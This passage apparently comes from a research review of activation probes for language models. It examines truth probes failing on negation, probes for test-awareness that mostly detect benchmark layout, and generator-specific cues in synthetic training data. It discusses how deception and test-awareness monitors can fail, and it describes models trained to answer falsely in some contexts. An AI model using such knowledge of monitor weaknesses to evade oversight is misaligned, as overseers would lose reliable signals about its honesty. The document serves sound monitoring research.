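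They then negated some of the facts. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," and its label changed from true to false. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%, but the probes scored only 37–41%. On statements about companies, accuracy fell from 72–77% to 43–56%.

Testing on a left-out subject had not revealed this fault because the sentences kept the same form. Nearly every statement in the collection, whether about hyenas or the Bank of Montreal, is a short affirmative sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed. A probe that detected any of these would do well on a new subject if the sentences were of the same kind.

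A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify each negated statement the same way as the original. It would be right only where it had been wrong on the original, which is 17% to 19% of the time. The actual scores are about halfway between that range and chance, so negation changed some of the probe's classifications, but not reliably.

To improve the probes' accuracy on negated statements, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative scientific facts. When they tested the probes on the negated facts again, accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth.

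This second test was harder than it looks because the 550 negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could fit that data well overall without fitting them. The training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement, so memorizing individual facts would have lowered the score. The first test doesn't have this problem because the scientific facts were not in its training data.

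Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and trains a probe to give the two statements outputs that are far apart and add up to 1. The probes met these conditions but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, because they had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, their average output was 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each were true.

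### Two directions in the activations

Marks and Tegmark replied that training on both statements and their negations makes probes generalize better. They attribute the negation failure to association, the cue in the Tripoli example, because its relationship to truth reverses when a statement is negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion is false. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. For statements about Spanish words, it went from 0.95 to −0.89.

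If a probe's training data include both statements and their opposites, association no longer predicts the label, so the probe has to use something else. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, average accuracy on other question sets improved, mostly because the probes did better on negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "x is smaller than y" to "x is larger than y" also helped, even though neither template contains "not". As a check, they trained probes only to tell likely from unlikely text, and these probes did worse than chance on some sets where the likely statements tended to be false.

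Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this explanation into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and form. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both forms. The vector t_P agrees with t_G on affirmative statements, but on negated ones it runs the opposite way, towards the false statements. Association would behave like t_P, although the formula doesn't say what t_P represents.

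The formula explains how a probe can do worse than guessing. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so this is the difference-of-means direction for a probe trained only on affirmative statements. True and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). The gap between their scores on that probe is the product of the two,

4(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. If the two are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe performs at chance. If t_P is longer, the ranking reverses. For example, if t_G and t_P are perpendicular with lengths 1 and 1.2, the gap is 9.76 for affirmative statements and −1.76 for negated ones. The probe would then score very well in a held-out test on affirmative statements but fail on negations of the same facts.

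With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements in training, t_P cancels and the difference of means is 2t_G. With 3% negated statements, about 93% of t_P remains. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were small neural networks, so this calculation doesn't strictly apply to them, but it suggests why 550 negated statements among more than 16,000 affirmative ones had so little effect.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the two directions in LLaMA3-8B using equal numbers of statements from six topics. Scores along t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Scores along t_P had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. The researchers built a classifier from t_G and a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements, and compared it with three standard methods. They trained all four on both kinds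 of statement.

| Method | Accuracy on a topic left out of training | Accuracy on replies in role-play scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bürger and colleagues' classifier | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

Ordinary logistic regression did as well as the new classifier on new topics, so the training data seem to matter more there than the method. The new classifier did better in role-play scenarios, such as one where the model plays an estate agent with a termite problem to hide. But Bürger sorted the 208 replies by hand, and the test used only the 104 that were clearly true or clearly false. The result for logistic regression also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

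The two directions also don't account for everything a probe can use. When Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. But a direction learned from the remaining activations, using affirmative and negated city statements, failed on other topics. Training on negations therefore removes one cue, but a probe trained on a single topic may still depend on features that correlate with truth only in that topic.

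### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

Whether a probe carries over to negated statements also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements alone and tested them on negations of the same statements, across six topics and eight models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version.

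Bao and colleagues attribute the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found to the model rather than the probe. They argue that more capable models represent truth in a consistent direction, which even simple probes can find, while less capable models do not. The four kinds of probe gave almost the same results from Llama-2-13B's chat version onward, which supports this view.

However, Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass even though it would be useless as a monitor. All eight models also come from two generations of one family, so the trend could be due to some other difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. And because the test statements were negations of the training statements, memorizing facts would again have lowered the scores.

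Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, attribute a much wider range of failures to the model. They propose that a model's representation of truth weakens as the wording becomes less like its training text. A probe would then lose accuracy on new wording even if it had found the right direction, because the activations would contain less information about truth.

An ordinary transfer test can't distinguish this from a badly trained probe. Haller and colleagues therefore altered the statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. They added typos and stray punctuation, rewrote the statements in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. A new probe can learn whatever direction works best for the new wording, so if it also does badly, the information is probably hard to find in the activations.

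They measured how unfamiliar a text was to a model by its *perplexity*, which is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

for a text of N tokens. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text, and less predictable text has a higher perplexity.

On Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order raised the text's perplexity, and the decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. It was slightly steeper on questions the model had answered correctly, so a right answer in the usual wording doesn't imply that the representation is robust to changes in wording. The pattern held to some degree in all four model families, but Gemma-3 4B was hardly affected and the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B,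 was affected most. This doesn't fit well with the idea that truth directions become more robust as models improve.

Negation was an exception. It didn't make the text less familiar, and probes trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as probes trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues therefore attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the trained probe, not to the model's representation. Bao and colleagues concluded the opposite.

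I think Bürger and colleagues' formula reconciles these results. Negated statements separate along t_G − t_P, so a probe trained on them can do well even in a model where t_P is long. A probe trained on affirmative statements uses t_G + t_P, and whether that direction also works for negated statements depends on how long t_P is in that model. Haller and colleagues showed that the information is present, and Bao and colleagues showed that in weaker models it doesn't lie along the same direction for affirmative and negated statements.

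Unfamiliarity may explain part of the loss from other changes of wording, but probably less when the new wording is ordinary English. For example, "The city of Tripoli is in Libya" is no stranger than "Tripoli is a city in Libya." Haller and colleagues acknowledge that stray punctuation is not a realistic test. They did not try natural paraphrases because it is hard to automatically generate ones that keep the meaning but are unfamiliar enough.

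Haller and colleagues' account also doesn't easily explain the effect of translation, which lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. But Bürger and colleagues found that probes trained on English statements lost only a few points of accuracy on German ones. Bürger, a native speaker, had checked those translations by hand, whereas Haller and colleagues used machine translation. Translation errors that changed the truth of some statements could explain part of the difference.

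### A name that changes the model's answers

A single word in the prompt can also change a model's output when the facts stay the same. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. On addition questions, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models, from eight original models and 12 question sets.

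A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to track either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. If the model has learned to answer Alice's prompts correctly, the two are the same on every such prompt, so a held-out test on Alice's prompts can't show which one the probe learned. They can differ on Bob's prompts. Mallen and colleagues measured AUROC on only the questions where Alice and Bob give different answers. A score of 1 means the probe always matches the correct answer, and 0 means it always matches Bob's.

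In the middle layers, the probes' outputs mostly matched the correct answers rather than Bob's. The best method was logistic regression on activations from two versions of each prompt, one with each possible answer added. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The same method recovered 75% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

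The layer mattered more for this transfer than for the held-out score. In later layers it was harder to predict whether a probe would follow the truth or the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose held-out AUROC was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.98, this would be the first layer to reach 0.956. A researcher who picked the layer with the best held-out score could easily end up with a later layer and a probe that followed Bob.

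These results are more encouraging than those for negation, but the change was smaller, since only the name differs between the two contexts in the addition questions. Mallen and colleagues also created Bob's errors through retraining that alters few of a model's weights, which may leave its original knowledge easier to find than in a model that came to give false answers in some other way.

### Detecting tests or detecting benchmark layout

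Prompt layout is an especially strong cue for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chats as examples of real use. Many benchmark questions have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, that users seldom use.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by building all four combinations of purpose and layout:

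- Benchmark questions from MMLU, ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
- First messages that real users had sent to a chatbot, from a collection called ShareGPT.
- The same kind of user messages, rewritten by the language model DeepSeek-V3 as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- The opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

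The probes were logistic regressions on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova first trained them the usual way, to distinguish 1,076 benchmark questions from 1,076 user messages. Benchmark questions were typically more than twice as long as user messages, so she selected user messages that matched their lengths. She then trained a second set of probes on all four combinations. The table shows the share of each kind of prompt that the layer 24 probes classified as a test.

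| Prompts | Correct verdict | Usual training | Training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Not a test | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User messages in benchmark layout | Not a test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is almost perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on. Devbunova held out no prompts when measuring this, because such probes reach nearly 100% anyway. But if all four kinds of prompt were equally common, the probe's accuracy would be about 51%. It flags nearly everything in benchmark layout and nothing else. Results were similar at every layer she reports.

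Two further checks support the layout explanation. When DeepSeek rewrote user messages in a formal, academic tone but kept them as free text, the probe flagged almost none of them. DeepSeek had also filled in an answer in some of the multiple-choice rewrites. When Devbunova removed these answers, the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe flagged rose from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the answers had been reducing the measured effect.

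Particular words can be as strong a cue as layout. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on sentences from the reasoning of the model Qwen3-32B, some of which a second language model had marked as showing awareness of a test. They reported 95.1% accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) used the same sentences to train a classifier that uses only which words occur, without activations, and it scored 96.5%. Its most useful words included "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". In Abdelnabi and Salem's split, 676 of the 1,370 test items also had a partner item in the training set, but the word classifier still scored 96.0% when partners were kept together and duplicates were excluded. The probe might detect more than these words, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it does.

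### Does training on all four combinations fix the probe?

Training on all four combinations cut false alarms on the rewritten user messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that the new probe learned the underlying concept, and *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise says the method recovers a genuine signal of context. The new probe doesn't depend on layout alone, because both layouts now include tests and non-tests.

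The probe may still depend on which dataset a prompt comes from. Devbunova pooled the four datasets and split them 80/20, so every held-out prompt came from a dataset that was also in training. A probe could score well just by learning which two datasets were labelled as tests. This would be easy in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a flat boundary can nearly always separate any two of four tight clusters from the other two. Marks's probes for arbitrary XORs, which had no obvious meaning, also scored almost perfectly on a random split.

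The datasets differ in ways unrelated to testing. Among the prompts in benchmark layout, DeepSeek wrote all the non-tests and none of the tests. Among the conversational prompts, the MuTual lines are shorter than the user messages, which Devbunova selected to be as long as benchmark questions. An opening line from a MuTual dialogue also contains little to suggest a test, because the question about the dialogue is missing. The probe identified 100% of these lines as tests, and it seems more likely to have recognized their style than their content. Devbunova calls these lines an approximation.

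Another of her results supports this. She ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models' safety. Neither collection was in the training data, and both probes classified every prompt as real use. She therefore warns against using such probes as general safety monitors. These prompts can look just like requests from a malicious user, so classifying them as real use is not clearly an error. But the MuTual lines also look like ordinary conversation, and the new probe classified all of them as tests after training on similar lines.

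A stricter test would use a probe trained on none of the datasets. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) come closer to this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, which builds its probe from only 16 pairs of matched prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a phrase like "You are talking to a real user", and the other contains one like "You are talking to an AI evaluator." The probe's direction is the average difference between the last-token activations of the two versions. Anything both versions share cancels out, so the direction can't come from the layout of a benchmark or the style of a chat collection.

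Heidari and colleagues used four datasets that they had not drawn on to build the direction. They calibrated with real conversations from WildChat, school mathematics from GSM8K and questions from TruthfulQA. They calculated the reported AUROC from only two of these datasets, comparing 100 other WildChat prompts with 100 from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and repeated the comparison with ten different samples. The best layer had an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters.

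This is far below the near-perfect scores of probes trained on the datasets themselves. It's probably a more realistic estimate of how well a probe for whether a model is being tested carries over to new prompts, but it may still be too high. At several layers the AUROC was below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models, so a probe at the wrong layer would rank real conversations as more test-like than tests. In the Nemotron model, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance. Early layers mostly represent wording, so that score could come from differences in style between WildChat and MASK.

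Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the direction affects what a model writes. In four of the models, they added it to the activations while the model was responding, and a second language model rated how much awareness of being tested each response showed, from 0 to 3. The average rating rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points, depending on the model. The direction therefore has some connection to the concept, or at least to the phrase "AI evaluator". But without this intervention, the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The rank correlation was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well.

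## What happens when the questions come from another writer or generator?

Two people who fill in the same template can produce different question sets, because each has favourite phrases, a usual sentence length and their own idea of a typical example. These habits are harmless if they are equally common in positive and negative items. But if a writer uses "it is well known that" mostly in true statements, the probe can use the phrase as a cue, even on the held-out statements, because the same writer wrote them.

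Language models easily produce such cues because researchers often prompt them differently for each class, as Azaria and Mitchell did for general science. Checkervarty gave each generator a definition of one class and one hand-written example, then asked for a batch of new examples. If the two hand-written examples differ in length or tone, the batches may differ in the same way.

Even a moderate difference can help a probe classify replies. Suppose a model's lies average 40 words and its honest replies average 25, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 words. A cut-off halfway between the averages classifies 77% of the replies correctly, and length alone has an AUROC of 0.86. A probe could score higher by combining several such differences, without any information about honesty.

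### Human writers

The problem predates machine-written question sets. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three language-understanding datasets written mostly by a few paid workers. Models scored higher when their input included the worker's identity, and models could identify the most productive workers from the text. Models often scored lower on items by workers who had written none of the training items. Geva and colleagues recommended that different people write the training and test items, which amounts to a grouped split by generator.

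Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, applied a test of this kind to probes. The concept was how well a language learner writes, on a five-level scale. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, five kinds of probe, and activations from seven models. Their measure of agreement, quadratic weighted kappa, is

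κ = 1 − (mean squared gap between predicted and actual level) / (the same gap with the predictions shuffled)

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

With 20% of the pooled essays held out, the probes averaged 0.587. When the researchers instead held out one whole collection at a time, the average fell about 35%, to 0.379. A simple model that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

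The held-out score was also a poor guide to which probe would do best on a new collection. The highest held-out score was 0.740, for a small neural network on the activations of Qwen3-8B, but that type of probe scored only 0.473 on missing collections. A linear regression on a much smaller model had a held-out score of 0.640 and did best on missing collections, at 0.520. (All four scores are for the best layer.)

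Part of the drop comes from differences in the collections' mix of levels, rather than from the writers' habits. Nearly all the Italian essays, 775 of 806, are at two lower-middle levels, while 373 of the 488 essays in one English collection are at the top two. A probe that only recognised the collection, and gave each essay that collection's average level rounded to the nearest whole level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on the pooled essays and 0 on any single collection. Leaving out a collection can also change the language, the essay topic and the people who assigned the levels, so the 35% doesn't measure the effect of new writers alone.

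### Ambition as written by GPT-4o

Abdelwahab and colleagues built their ambition, investigation, democracy and envy probes from machine-written data in a typical way, but did more than most to remove incidental differences that could give away the label. They collected 30,000 short passages from old books as templates. For each template, the language model GPT-4o wrote one passage with the concept and, under a separate prompt, one without it, both with the template's sentence structure. In the ambitious version of one template, a confident Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year." In the other version, Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something.

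GPT-4o then labelled all the passages again under a third prompt, which the researchers had refined until the resulting labels agreed with more than 90% of at least 360 human labels. They kept only pairs whose two labels were opposite. This filtering makes the templates equally common in both classes, so a probe can't use sentence structure as a cue, at least where GPT-4o followed the template.

Word choice is harder to balance. In Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition reached 92% accuracy on the last token's activation at the final layer and 87% on the average of the token vectors that enter the first layer. The model has not yet combined the tokens at that point, so the average records which words occur but not how they relate to each other. A probe can therefore get most of the advantage over guessing from word choice alone.

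This doesn't make the probe invalid, since ambitious people do talk about goals and milestones. But the list could also contain words that GPT-4o favours when prompted for ambition, and the held-out accuracy is the same either way.

The two control experiments can't show whether the probe would work on questions from another writer or generator. Accuracy fell to about 50% when Abdelwahab and colleagues randomized the training labels, and a probe with only 80 weights still reached 88% at the final layer. A probe that detected words GPT-4o tends to use would pass both tests, because randomizing the labels would also break the link between those words and the labels, and a simple cue needs few weights.

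Abdelwahab and colleagues also ran the probes on 50 stories per concept. Each story had 32 sentences, and the concept appeared in only two of them. The ambition probe's average output was above 0.5 in those two sentences and below it elsewhere. This is good evidence that the probe works on longer texts, but GPT-4o wrote the stories as well. They acknowledge that their test accuracy may be misleading because one model produced all the data using the same prompts. Testing the probes on a few hundred passages by another writer would be more informative than testing them on thousands more from GPT-4o.

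### Training on generated conversations and testing on others

McKenzie and colleagues made this kind of test for their high-stakes probes. They trained on synthetic conversations and tested on material from existing collections: chatbot conversations, medical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and records of a model using software tools. Checkervarty reused those four test sets and added ten more for two other concepts, for a total of 6,462 conversations. The three concepts were:

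- high-stakes, meaning that the situation could have serious consequences;
- harmful, meaning that the assistant's reply could harm a person;
- instruction, meaning that the reply does what the user asked.

In all six instruction sets and three of the four harmful sets, each positive item has a negative partner with the same user message and a different reply. A probe that detected only the topic would score at chance on these sets.

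Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B wrote the training data. Each wrote 600 conversations per concept from a general prompt, which described only the concept, and 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, mostly using activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B. The ceiling is the AUROC of the same kind of probe trained on other items from the test set's source. The table gives the average over the four generators at 590 conversations.

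| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Harmful | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 or more |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ceilings are nearly equal, so the activations contain enough information to detect all three concepts about equally well. The generated data limit the instruction probes. If a researcher knew nothing about the conversations her monitor would run on, 590 generated examples would give her an instruction probe with an AUROC of 0.71. That figure may be slightly too high, because Checkervarty decided when to stop training each probe by checking it on other items from the test sets' sources, which the researcher wouldn't have.

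More data from one generator sometimes made a probe worse. With Llama's conversations and the general prompt, the instruction probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 after 80 conversations to 0.71 after 590. The probe may have gradually come to depend on features that only Llama's conversations had, but Checkervarty did not test that explanation. Probes trained on the other three generators' instruction data scored lower at 80 conversations but improved with more.

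### How much does the choice of generator matter?

To compare how much data each probe needed, Checkervarty fitted a curve to its AUROC after n training conversations:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k sets how steeply it climbs. The *half-gain size*, m, is the number of conversations that produces half the total improvement. For example, if L = 0.5, U = 0.96, m = 7 and k = 1, the probe has an AUROC of 0.73 after 7 conversations and 0.92 after 70.

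The median half-gain size was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction. Across 383 curves from four models and both prompts, the concept and test set together accounted for 42–45% of the variance in the logarithm of m, compared with 3–5% for the generator.

That small share is an average over three quite different concepts. For the instruction curves alone, the generator accounted for 22–25% of the variance, about as much as the test set. The estimates are also rough, since the 95% interval for m spanned more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

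Two generators can also require the same amount of data and still produce probes of different quality. With the detailed prompt and 590 conversations, instruction probes had an AUROC of 0.93 with DeepSeek's data and 0.71 with Nemotron's. No generator was best throughout. DeepSeek's instruction data gave the best probe at 590 conversations, but Llama's did at 80. Llama's harmful data gave the worst probe at 590.

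If each generator's habits are a problem, combining generators should help, because a cue that appears in only a quarter of the data is less useful to the probe. It did help for the "high-stakes" concept. Checkervarty pooled 50 conversations from each of the four generators, and probes trained on the pool had an average AUROC of 0.94. With the same general prompt, probes trained on a single generator's data averaged no more than 0.90, even with 590 conversations. But pooling made almost no difference for "harmful", and for "instruction" the pooled data gave worse results than Llama's data alone on four of the six test sets.

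Checkervarty tried another remedy, removing the generated conversations whose class was easiest to guess from their words, but the average AUROC changed by less than 0.001. These conversations came from attempts to fool the probes, so the result may not apply to ordinary generated data. Still, together with the pooling results, it suggests that obvious differences in vocabulary are not the main reason instruction probes fall short.

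### More kinds of conversation or more of each?

Checkervarty's explanation is that "following instructions" covers kinds of conversation that share little a probe can use. One instruction test set contrasts answers with needless refusals, and another contrasts answers to the user's latest question with answers to an earlier one. To measure how well these kinds can replace each other, Checkervarty trained probes on one kind alone, on the whole mixture, and on the mixture without that kind.

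For every concept, a probe needed few generated conversations of the tested kind to reach half of its improvement. The median number, or half-gain size, was 11 for instruction and 7 for both harmful and high-stakes, though a finished probe needs more. With the whole mixture of kinds, the medians were 117 for instruction, 18 for harmful and 8 for high-stakes. When Checkervarty removed the tested kind from the mixture, the remaining kinds still produced 95% of the gain for high-stakes and 90% for harmful, but only 67% for instruction.

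A common recommendation is to spend a data budget on breadth, meaning more kinds of conversation, before depth, meaning more of each kind. These results support breadth for instruction, because each kind has to be in the training data. For high-stakes, one kind covers most of the others, so extra kinds add little. Checkervarty still advises including every kind in the prompt, and offers a rule for deciding how many conversations to generate:

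R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

K is the number of kinds, and T is the average AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. R is the multiplier for the half-gain size of a single kind. If a probe trained on one kind works perfectly on the rest, T = 1 and R = 1. If it does no better than chance, T = 0.5 and R = K, so each kind needs its own full set of questions.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a much broader training set for lie detection, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, including deception games and conversations that pressure a model to lie. The set is still "largely artificial", and 19 of the families, with 76% of the transcripts, consist of items from existing datasets with follow-up questions added. The research organisation FAR.AI then built a separate, fully synthetic set of scenarios in which models act as agents. *SynthDeception* (2026) uses it both to train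 new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of increasing size. Such a test can show whether a probe depends on how one set was built, but if both sets are synthetic, it can't rule out that the probe relies on a cue common to machine-written text.

### Do generated sets overstate transfer?

A practitioner can calculate T from generated data alone, which makes the rule convenient, but transfer between kinds was worse when Checkervarty calculated T with conversations from the test sets' sources. The middle column of this table shows results for probes trained on one generated kind and tested on the other kinds in the test sets themselves.

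| Concept | Trained and tested on generated data | Trained on generated data, tested on real data | Trained and tested on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

"Real" here only means that the conversations came from existing collections. Some of the replies are template refusals or a language model's rewrites.

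Smaller training sets could explain the lower transfer in real data. Checkervarty does not report how many conversations each of these probes was trained on, but it can't be more than the number available. A generated set of 600 has about 150 conversations per kind for high-stakes and harmful, and about 100 for instruction. The real sets have between 274 and 1,028 per kind for high-stakes, 44 to 134 for harmful, and 66 to 68 for instruction.

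Training set size therefore can't easily explain the gap for high-stakes, where more real data were available than generated data. It could explain some of the gap for the other two concepts. But even for those concepts, real conversations of a single kind were enough to train a probe that was nearly perfect on that kind, with fitted levels of 0.98 or more for most sets. What the probes learned didn't carry over to the other kinds.

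The middle column is more direct evidence, because the probes and training data are the same as in the first column and only the test conversations differ. AUROC falls by 0.13 to 0.18. However, Checkervarty's appendix gives the same figures for a different measure, in which probes trained on each of the other kinds are tested in turn on one target. One of the two sets of figures may be a copying error, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

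The fall has two plausible explanations, and either would make transfer look better than it is. A generator may use the same cue in every kind of conversation, for example by making all disobedient replies sound evasive, and a probe could then transfer between the generated kinds by detecting that cue. Or the generated kinds may differ less from each other than the collections they imitate do, so the probe could have learned the concept but only for a narrow range of conversations.

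The difference between generated and real data is most striking for needless refusals. A probe trained on generated refusals had an AUROC of 0.90 on the other generated kinds of instruction conversation. A probe trained on real refusals had an AUROC of 0.56 on the other real kinds, which is close to guessing. Every negative reply in the real refusal set is a template refusal, so a probe can do very well on that set by recognising refusals, without learning anything about whether a reply follows instructions.

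This also affects the estimate of how many training conversations a probe needs. For instruction, generated data give T = 0.80, so R = 3, and a half-gain size of 11 for one kind implies 33 for the mixture. The measured median was 117, so a researcher who relied on generated data alone would have planned for less than a third of what the instruction probe needed. Real data give T = 0.59 and R = 5.1, which implies 87 conversations, and the measured median was 75. The rule's estimates were closer to the measured values for the other two concepts. The three concepts ranked the same in generated and real data, so generated sets can still indicate which concept will need the most varied training data.

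### Adding machine-written positives to real ones

Sometimes a researcher has many real negative items but only a few real positives, and asks a language model to write more positives. Machine-written text then appears only in the positive class, so signs of machine writing become a cue for the label.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tried this with spam. They started with 1 to 10 real spam emails, had GPT-4o-mini write more, and tested the probes on real emails from the same collection. For the five best probe designs, doubling the number of spam examples this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average. With false alarms on 1% of ordinary emails, it also raised the share of spam caught by about 10 percentage points. Doubling the number of real spam emails helped roughly as much. Averaged over all 13 designs, tripling the number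 of spam examples with generated emails worked best. Tenfold and twentyfold increases made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to start from.

The share of machine-written positives may explain this. If a researcher doubles a set of five real spam emails by adding five generated ones, a probe still has to classify the real half correctly. With a twentyfold increase, 95 of the 100 positives are machine-written, so a probe that detects only GPT-4o-mini's style would get 95% of the training positives right but be useless on real spam.

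Tyagi and Heimersheim likewise suspect that the probes began to fit the generator's style. They also found that some generated emails were very similar, so the larger sets contained less new information than their size implies. Lack of variety would explain why the benefit levels off, but a fall in accuracy suggests the extra emails did some harm.

A possible remedy is to have the generator write negatives too, so that its style appears in both classes. Checkervarty did something similar by having language models write conversations that a probe would misclassify. It added each successful attempt to the training data, along with a minimally edited version from the opposite class. When the attacking models had a description of the test conversations, ten rounds of this raised the average AUROC by 0.12 for instruction, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful. For all three concepts,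 the probes still did no better than those trained on the best set of ordinary generated conversations.

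## What happens when the questions come from a different period?

Three things can change between when a probe's training questions are written and when the probe is used. Wording can become outdated, as it did when Swaziland changed its name to Eswatini in 2018. Facts can also change, and if they change after the model's *cut-off* (the end of its training data), the model won't have learned about the change. Developers also update their models, so a probe fitted to one version's activations may have to run on another's.

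### Reading the age of a text

Suppose the researcher takes 250 true statements from a 2015 encyclopaedia and asks a language model to write 250 false ones in 2026. The true statements mention Swaziland and Twitter, while the false ones mention Eswatini and X. A probe that detects only the age of the text would label the old statements true and the new ones false. After a random split, it could score close to 100% on the held-out statements. If all the test statements dated from 2026 and half were true, it would label every one false and score 50%.

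A split grouped by period can't expose this fault, because all the 2015 statements are true. If she held them out, the probe would be trained only on false statements. She needs true and false statements from both years. Preferably the same kind of writer would produce both classes, since here an encyclopaedia's editors wrote one and a language model wrote the other.

Linear probes can easily pick up a text's age. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes to predict when *New York Times* headlines were published, using 28,389 headlines from 2010 to 2020. On held-out headlines, probes on Llama-2-70B's activations explained 75% of the variance in publication dates, and probes on the 7B version's activations explained 56%. Much of this predictive power probably comes from the events in the headlines rather than their style, but a truth probe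 could use either.

Researchers have already run into this problem in *membership inference*, the task of working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as positive items and pages from after the start of 2023 as negative items. These labels were reasonable for any model trained between those dates, but a method could score well just by telling old pages from new ones.

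*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested classifiers that predict whether a text was in a model's training data without access to the model. One looked for dates in the text. A stronger one used only which words occurred, and was trained on 80% of WikiMIA and tested on the other 20%. On all eight benchmarks in the study, such classifiers beat the best published methods that had access to a model.

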